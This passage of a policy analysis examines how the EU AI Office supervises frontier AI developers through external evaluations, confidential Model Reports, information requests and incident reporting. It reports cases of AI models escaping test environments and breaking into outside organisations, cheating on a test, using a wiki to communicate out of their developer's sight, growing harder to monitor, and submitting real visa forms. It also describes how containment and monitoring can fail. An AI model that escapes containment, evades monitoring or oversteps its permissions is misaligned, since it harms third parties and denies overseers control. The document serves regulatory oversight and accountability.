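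There is no sign that the Code's suggestion of giving evaluators 20 business days changed what companies did. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more time than those of Claude Sonnet 4, although the Act's duties had begun to apply in between. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, a month after the AI Office gained the power to fine the company, and Apollo had three days to test it. An evaluator with ready-made tests can need less than 20 business days, and the Code allows for that. But Apollo gave the short window as one reason why the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, so three days does not look adequate for that test. The AI Office has begun to ask about evaluators' access, among other subjects.

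External testing had other setbacks in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK institute could not properly check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix. Later in the year, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. This would not in itself breach the Code, which lets companies choose their evaluators, but it shows how easily a company can leave out an experienced evaluator.

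Developers became somewhat more open about results. In the Astra system card, OpenAI published the UK institute's finding that Astra had attacked outside targets in simulated exercises, as well as Apollo's doubts about its own results. Google also became less secretive. Its announcement of Gemini 3 in November 2025 named the UK institute and Apollo as outside testers, although *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) used Google DeepMind as its example of a company that does not name them. The Code may have encouraged this, but it does not require companies to name their evaluators publicly.

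The biggest expansion was in a kind of testing that the Code does not mention. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first two:

- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses.
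- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues attribute these commitments to public and political pressure, and note that disputes over publishing the findings had already begun. The Code is unlikely to have caused the commitments, because embedded assessments mostly examine how a company uses AI internally, while the Code's external evaluations cover a model's risks before it goes on the market. If anything, regulators are now following the companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs.

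The voluntary policies have barely changed. Anthropic's 2026 policy and Google DeepMind's policy provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible" in its Preparedness Framework. A company that relied on those words to skip external testing of a new flagship model would probably be breaking the Code. The Code therefore sets a firmer minimum than the companies set for themselves. However, outside testing at Anthropic and OpenAI already exceeded that minimum in most respects except the time allowed and the testing of manipulation.

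### Who decides what a test proves

Even with plenty of time and access, evaluators have little control over what a company concludes from their work. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. These decisions involve value judgements, but developers can present them as technical details.

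In one of the essay's examples, OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous abilities and counted refusals as successes because it assumed that Astra could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 50 and refuses 30. It scores 50 percent if refusals count as successes and 20 percent if they count as failures. If the company's risk tier starts at 40 percent, the counting rule determines whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

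OpenAI made the cautious choice here. Martino Lena accepts that it was defensible but objects that nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as a choice. OpenAI reported in the same system card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it saw the model's alignment as the main protection. Better measurement would not settle whether that risk was reasonable.

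Standard tests and pass marks set by the AI Office would soon be out of date. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for malicious instructions hidden in outside content because recent models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them. A fixed official test would have the same problem, and companies could train their models to pass it. Martino Lena also thinks fixed standards are too optimistic. The essay instead proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Companies would have to explain what they decided at each point, which would make their decisions easier to compare.

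The Code already limits developers' discretion more than the essay suggests. A company that counted a model's refusals as proof that it lacked a capability would struggle to defend that, because Appendix 3.2 requires the company to minimise the risk of underestimating the model. Its Model Report must explain how it scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office could use this information to spot a misleading scoring rule, but the public could not.

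Outside evaluators can also choose different tests and get different results. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits, which Astra never attacked. The UK institute built its own simulation, based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software, and left internet access switched on as if by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected a simulation, which may have affected its behaviour. Still, OpenAI's test alone would have given a more favourable impression of the model.

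This answers the part of the criticism about measurement, but the company still decides what to do with the results. OpenAI had both sets of results when it released Astra. The Code does not specify how much weight OpenAI should have given the UK institute's findings, but it does require OpenAI to tell the AI Office whether and how its external evaluators influenced the decision.

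## What developers must now show the AI Office

OpenAI must give that explanation in a Model Report, which Commitment 7 requires for every model with systemic risk. These reports are one of the Code's clearest additions to earlier practice. They are mostly confidential, so outsiders know about the AI Office's scrutiny mainly from the formal requests for information it began sending in August 2026.

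### What goes into a Model Report

Much of a Model Report covers the same ground as a good system card. It describes how the company built the model, what the model can do, how testers measured the risks and which safeguards the company added. Besides the company's justification for accepting the risks, the Code also requires several things that system cards often leave out:

- a comparison of each risk with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out, which shows how heavily the company relies on the safeguards;
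- random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request;
- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything;
- the known limits of the safeguards (for example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot);
- any available reports from external evaluators and outside security reviewers, or a justification for not using external evaluators;
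- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ.

The last item, the outline, is the most unusual because it gives the regulator some warning of the next model, unlike a system card, which describes a finished one.

Measure 7.5 also requires companies to report developments that matter beyond the model itself, such as a much more efficient model design or a way to train large models across many scattered sites. They must also report anything that affects how well safeguards work. The Code gives the example of a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

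The company writes nearly all of this itself. One exception is that external evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access they received, if the company arranges it.

### When a report is due

A company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the company's reasons for going ahead with the model and describe any material changes to the systemic risk landscape, as set out in Measure 7.5.

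The Code gives the AI Office no right to approve a model before release, so a company can release one without waiting for the Office to respond to its report. The Office might not start reading the report until after the release.

Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the discussion of risk tiers, goes on sale to vetted security firms on Monday 1 March 2027. With an interim report on that day, the company has until 22 March to send the full one. After that, several things could force an update:

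- In May, the company wants to let Heron run code on its customers' own networks. Because this is a deliberate change that materially affects what the model can do, the company must redo the full risk assessment and update the report before offering the feature.
- In July, the company discovers that one of the vetted firms has been reselling access. Its case for releasing Heron depended on the vetting, so it must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", a period the Code does not define. It then has five business days to send the new version.
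- In August, a similar model from another developer causes a serious incident. If that gives the company reasonable grounds to doubt its own case for Heron, it has to update the report again.

The most capable models also need a new report at least every six months. A company can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the model is similarly safe to an existing one, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. The six-month rule probably matters least for companies that replace their flagship model every few months, because they will be writing new reports anyway.

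### What the public gets to see

Commitment 10 contains separate duties to keep records and to publish information. The records include detailed descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards, and of how it fits into the company's products, along with the key decisions about risk and the reasons for them. The company doesn't have to keep all the records in one place, but it must be able to assemble them when the AI Office asks.

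The duty to publish is weaker than the duty to report to the AI Office. Companies need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, and a summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Companies can remove anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra went well beyond that minimum by including unfavourable findings from named evaluators. A developer that already publishes detailed system cards can probably satisfy the publication duty without writing anything new, but the same isn't true of the confidential report.

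| | Model Report | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The AI Office | Customers, researchers and the press |
| Who decides the contents | The Code sets a detailed minimum | Mostly the developer, though California's law sets a minimum |
| Case for accepting the risk | Required, with safety margins | Varies by developer |
| Examples from tests | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Examples the developer selects |
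| Plans for the next six months | Required in outline | Rare |
| After release | Updates when the case for release weakens, and at least every six months for most top models | Updates at the developer's discretion |

Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports are closer to a Model Report than its system cards are, because they contain long arguments about how much risk remains. They came after the Code, but Anthropic described them as part of its own policy.

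### What is known about the reports already delivered

Very little of what developers show the AI Office is public. The Office does not appear to have published a list of the Model Reports it has received, and the large developers have not released theirs in full. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, should each have a report because they came out after the Act's duties began to apply.

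A report that was due may have arrived late or incomplete. The Commission had told signatories that in the first year it would treat those who hadn't fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith and work with them on it. A company could therefore have sent a thin report for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the AI Office accusing it of breaking the Code.

It makes sense to keep the reports' contents secret, because a full report describes how a company protects its model from theft and may describe how testers got past its safeguards. But these reasons don't apply to basic facts such as how many reports the AI Office has received and how many were late. If the Office published those figures, outsiders could at least tell whether companies were meeting the deadlines.

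### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, thought the request was more complicated than its title suggested. Until then, in Mätzler's experience, the Office's supervision had been very cooperative.

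The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, under which a company may decline to answer a simple request but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act's procedure looks similar in practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which broke the news on 26 August, reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not responding.

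Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv in an interview. They covered:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal them.
- **External evaluation:** how much access companies give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
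- **Monitoring:** how companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release.

Virkkunen gave the same three subjects in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Five days earlier, she had told the Act's Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

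The stated reason for the requests was to make sure the companies had good protections in place. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. The Commission therefore seems to have used the requests to get information it had not obtained through informal conversations.

The Commission has not named the companies that received the August requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen confirmed in a Reuters interview that the Commission had sent requests to Chinese companies (*EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, Dunya News). DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, but the Act applies to any of their models on the EU market.

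News reports differ on how many companies received the questions. Reuters reported that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security in late August, with questions on transparency and copyright following later. Euractiv reported that the safety questions went to leading developers, and that the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

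Euractiv's version is more likely to be right. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, and the Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover far fewer than 30 companies. It also fits Mätzler's account, in which only some recipients got the extra safety questions. (The Reuters article also puts the maximum fine at 7 percent of turnover, which is the Act's limit for prohibited uses of AI. For general-purpose models it is 3 percent.)

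The August questions overlap heavily with what a Model Report should contain. A signatory already has to describe its security measures, the access it gave external evaluators and whether their findings influenced its decision. If every company had given the AI Office a complete and convincing report, the Office would have had less reason to ask about these subjects.

That does not prove the reports were bad. Some recipients had not signed the Code, so they did not have to submit a Model Report, and older models do not need one yet. The AI Office may also have wanted the same information through a procedure with clearer penalties. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, but with a poor Model Report it would first have to decide whether the company had breached Article 55.

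### The requests about escaped models

The AI Office made its next round of requests because models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

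The Commission has confirmed this round and named both recipients. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, explains that the panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment;
- whether any of them affected the EU;
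- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the news outlet Rapporteur (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Code gives a similar example, a less readable chain of thought. OpenAI had already disclosed the problem in Astra's system card, so the Commission may have been following up on something the AI Office already knew.

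These requests concerned an unreleased model, and Model Reports largely miss such models. A company must submit a report only when it puts a model on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released the model that breached Hugging Face. Before the breach, the AI Office would probably have had no report on it. Afterward, OpenAI might have had to update its reports on similar models, since the Code lists incidents involving a similar model as a possible reason for an update.

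The same gap creates a legal problem for the AI Office. The Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in October argued that it therefore does not cover testing, but Virkkunen told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire lifecycle. According to people familiar with the case, the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though that theory is untested. The question about changes in safety practice has a stronger legal basis, because those practices also protect models already on the market.

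By 6 December 2026, the Commission had both companies' replies but had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. No developer has yet been publicly found to have breached the safety duties, and the AI Office has not announced a fine.

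### Whether the AI Office can check what it receives

The AI Office can examine a company's models directly instead of relying only on its documents. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model, including the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while using it. The Commission can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, or more. It can also order the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

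External evaluators chosen by a developer rarely get anything close to this. But the AI Office cannot use this power whenever it likes. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel formally warns of a systemic risk. An evasive answer can therefore give the Office grounds to evaluate the model.

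Staffing is a tighter limit on the AI Office. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Both figures are well below what the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had wanted.

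The safety unit has forty people, roughly one for each model above the Act's computing threshold by Prović's 2025 count. They also have to review frameworks, follow up on incidents and prepare any enforcement cases. They can read a few dozen reports a year carefully, but could repeat at most a small share of the tests in them.

The AI Office can get outside help from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts can advise on evaluation methods and warn of systemic risks, according to the European Commission. The Office can also hire independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When it checks their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with the company or another provider in at least the previous twelve months. This safeguard is sensible but may count against many of the people who know frontier models best, because they gained their experience working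 for developers. Christoph described the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the AI Office could compel anyone to cooperate. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that the EU had obtained access after a delay. There is no public sign that the AI Office has used its power to order an evaluation.

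The AI Office is considering a more ambitious approach, embedded evaluations like those METR has carried out inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announced a workshop on them for January 2027. The Office is still asking basic questions, such as how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and who should decide whether they are qualified. For some time, it probably won't be able to rely on such evaluations to check a Model Report.

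### How much a confidential report can change

One view is that a regulator's attention is enough to make companies more careful, even if the public never sees the reports. A Model Report commits a company to a dated, written argument. If Heron's developer writes that its vetting will keep criminals out, and it later emerges that nobody checked the customers, the AI Office has the claim on file. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and that period restarts when it takes action in the case. Lawyers and executives tend to read a document more closely when someone could use it against the company.

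The AI Office can also compare developers in a way nobody else can. If two developers report similar scores on hacking tests but only one treats the risk as serious, the Office can ask the other to explain why it does not.

Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties applying to the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms which might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission was asking detailed questions. The comparison is encouraging, but the article gives no example of a platform changing a particular practice, and the Commission had a larger and more experienced team for that law.

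Others argue that reports are of little use to a regulator that cannot verify them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Christoph similarly worries that paperwork could satisfy the law without producing useful safety information.

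The AI Office can check some company claims more easily than others. If a company reports that an evaluator had 20 business days with a model, the Office can ask the evaluator. If it reports that the model completed 27 of 50 hacking tasks, the Office could rerun some of them with ordinary access to the model. The Office would find it much harder to check remotely whether a company's test environment would contain a model that was trying to escape.

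The summer's incidents illustrate this. If OpenAI had described its containment to the AI Office in June 2026, it would presumably have called the containment adequate, perhaps in good faith. Someone would have had to test the environment to find the weakness, because a closer reading of the description would not necessarily have revealed it.

The AI Office has questioned developers, but nobody has yet identified a test, safeguard or release that a developer changed as a result. OpenAI released Astra ten days after the August requests, which covered evaluators' access, and one evaluator had been given only three days with the model. However, it is not publicly known whether OpenAI received that request, and ten days would have been too short to reorganise its testing.

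The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic may describe such a change, since the AI Office asked both companies what they had changed after the incidents. Those replies are confidential, and opening formal proceedings would not by itself make them public. A settlement might reveal more. Under Article 93, a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to specific rules for containing models during tests, and the Commission published them, outsiders could compare them with the company's earlier practice.

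## Reporting serious incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic may already have had a duty to report the escaped models before the AI Office asked about them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to tell the Office about serious incidents, and Commitment 9 of the Code explains how. In July 2025, none of the leading Western developers had published a policy for reporting such incidents to a government. A year later, OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This is probably the best example so far of a developer doing something new because of EU rules. However, OpenAI filed no formal report on another episode that came to light that September, and probably none on a second.

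### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires a report to cover possible corrective measures. Under the article, reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

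- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The harm must actually have happened. If an AI agent shut down a power station and engineers restarted it the next day, the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about the confusion. The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning complete products, while Article 55 regulates the models inside them, so the definition fits poorly when a model is running in a developer's own test environment.

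Under the Act, a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident only if it causes one of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance is not binding. The Code also treats breaches as serious incidents and gives them their own reporting deadline, so signatories commit to reporting a type of incident that the Act may leave out.

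### What a company must report, and when

Commitment 9 applies before anything has gone wrong. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, signatories must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, companies that build on the model and other outsiders a clear way to report them. According to a recital in the Code, the relevant information is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns what happened (European Commission).

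A report on a serious incident has to include when it happened, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, what the company is doing about it and an analysis of the root cause. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
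| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, even if it has not finished investigating. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

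Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, learns on 6 September 2027 that criminals used the model to permanently destroy a water company's control systems. The developer must send a first report by 8 September and an update by 6 October. If it resolves the incident on 1 November, it must send the final report by 31 December. If the criminals had only broken in and copied files, the developer would have until 11 September to send the first report.

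A company might stay silent because it fears that a report will look like a confession. The Code's recital therefore states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal notes that the Commission makes the same point about its reporting template, which it published in November 2025. This reassurance is useful but limited, because the AI Office can still use what it learns to ask harder questions or open a case. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which the Code does not offer, to encourage early and candid reports.

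### Near misses

The Code also uses the category of near misses, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. An example would be an agent that escapes its test environment and accesses the internet without damaging anything.

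Signatories do not have to send the AI Office a separate report on every near miss, but they have to take near misses into account in their own risk management. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, identifies three places where this matters:

- Under Measure 2.1, a company uses information about near misses to identify the risks its model poses.
- Under Measure 1.3, it must reassess its Code framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable.
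- Under Measure 7.6, near misses can be grounds for updating a Model Report.

The AI Office may therefore learn about a near miss indirectly, through a revised framework or Model Report. Measure 1.3 also covers near misses involving "similar models". If Google learned that an OpenAI agent had escaped, it might have to check whether its own framework was still adequate. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn from incidents.

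GovAI wants regulators to require companies to report near misses. This makes sense for AI agents, since an escape that does no damage can reveal the same weakness as one that does. But companies would report far more events, and the AI Office's small safety unit would have to work out which ones mattered.

### What developers had promised before

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic's closest commitment was a promise to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reached one of its thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises concerned what a model could do, so either company could keep its promise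 without ever reporting an accident. The Institute found no similar promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

The companies did publish some information about misuse. OpenAI had been reporting since February 2024 on hackers and propagandists it had caught using its models, and Anthropic and Google had published similar reports. These reports showed a willingness to disclose problems, but they described misuse by outsiders, and the companies chose which cases to include. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the Institute found the details of how this worked unclear.

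OpenAI told the Institute that it had internal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, and gave the example of withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. This is weak evidence about reporting, because a company can respond well to an incident without telling a regulator.

Rules from 2023 already required the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to report unlawful content and certain misuse to the authorities. However, those rules are about controlling information, and the Institute noted that they have no direct connection to catastrophic risks.

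### The incidents of 2026

Four incidents provide most of the evidence on whether developers now report:

| Incident | When it happened | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breached Hugging Face | July 2026 | An incident report |
| OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki | Spring 2026 | Disputed; probably no formal report |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems | May 2026 | No formal report by 18 September |
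| An Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations | Summer 2026 | Voluntary documents; no formal report publicly confirmed |

#### Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but said it did not know which model was behind the attack. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

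The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and that no customer data was stolen. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added that the models had also breached four other platforms.

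Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and GovAI both confirm that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. The date of the report does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline.

It is also unclear whether the Act required a report. Fischer and Presta doubt it because nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure failed, and the breach did not clearly cause any of the other listed harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Code strengthens the case for reporting, since a break-in at another company is a natural example of a cybersecurity breach.

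OpenAI's report is good evidence that the EU rules had an effect. The company had no earlier written commitment to notify a government, and GovAI notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The AI Office could not yet impose fines when the breach happened. OpenAI most likely took Article 55 and its signature on the Code seriously enough to report a borderline case.

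OpenAI may have had little to lose by reporting the incident, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and OpenAI was about to admit its part or had just done so. A better test is whether a developer reports an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether the regulator was working through a confidential report or had received none. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complaining at the end of July that Europe's response "has been silence".

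#### The German-language wiki

Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months, the agents wrote about 18,000 posts there and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

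Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a report about it. Hennis, who runs a compliance training business, wrote the same. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki.

Regnier's remarks, as quoted by The Next Web, do not show whether OpenAI's incident report was about the wiki. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they planned, then added, "Beyond the incident report, we remain in close contact with OpenAI." The business news site PYMNTS, which also relied on Reuters, gives a similar account. Regnier did not mention the wiki in any of the quoted remarks, and OpenAI had already reported the Hugging Face breach, so "the incident report" could easily have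 been that one.

Euractiv is more likely to be right. It covered Regnier's warning itself, and when it returned to the subject on 18 September, it made clear that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. By then, the claim that OpenAI had reported the wiki had been circulating for more than a week.

OpenAI may not have broken any rule if it did not report the wiki, since nothing was stolen and Hennis struggled to fit the episode into any part of the Act's definition. If it did report the wiki, it went further than the Act clearly required. Hennis plausibly suggests that it would have done so because a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after OpenAI had admitted that it needed to disclose more.

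The wiki fits the idea of a near miss better. The agents had found a way to communicate outside OpenAI's control, and the next group of agents to find one might use it to cause harm. If the AI Office had known about this in the spring, it could have asked OpenAI about containment before the Hugging Face breach. But a near-miss rule would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing.

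Hennis is too confident that searching public forums for patterns of use, one of the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, would have caught the agents. The measure covers models already on the market, a company can choose other methods, and a neglected wiki is not an obvious place to look. OpenAI would have done better to monitor the agents' activity from its own side.

#### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public online registry of software packages that programmers download and reuse. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

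A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report.

Euractiv's headline overstates the evidence by presenting this as a failure to follow EU rules. Euractiv acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to count. An unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw probably would not count under the Act, and OpenAI disputed that there had been such an attempt. Euractiv also infers, more convincingly, that OpenAI may have been reading "serious incident" narrowly, because it reported only Hugging Face, the worst of its known incidents.

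Outside researchers brought both the RubyGems and wiki incidents to light, so the AI Office depended on luck as well as developers' honesty. In October, members of the Act's Scientific Panel expressed concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

#### Anthropic's model and the three organisations

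Over the same summer, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Anthropic published a detailed report on its models' breakouts, which Fischer and Presta cite as an example of frontier companies policing themselves.

It is not publicly known when Anthropic first contacted the AI Office, or whether the documents it volunteered included a serious-incident report under Article 55. This matters because the Code specifies what an incident report must contain and when it is due, whereas a company can choose what to volunteer.

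Anthropic was willing to report at least some odd model behaviour to a government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which was processed. Anthropic told the US government about the episode and disclosed it publicly in October.

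This was much less serious than a break-in, and no EU rule required Anthropic to tell American officials. Anthropic's decision to tell them anyway suggests that it would have reported some incidents without the Code.

Other cases that autumn involved long reporting delays. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public.

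OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Commitment 9 is designed to prevent this kind of delay by requiring a first report within days and letting the company add the rest later. OpenAI had agreed to that approach in Europe more than a year earlier but had not made it routine elsewhere.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

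OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid much of this argument if the Act did not apply to their tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The models in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were in testing when they escaped.

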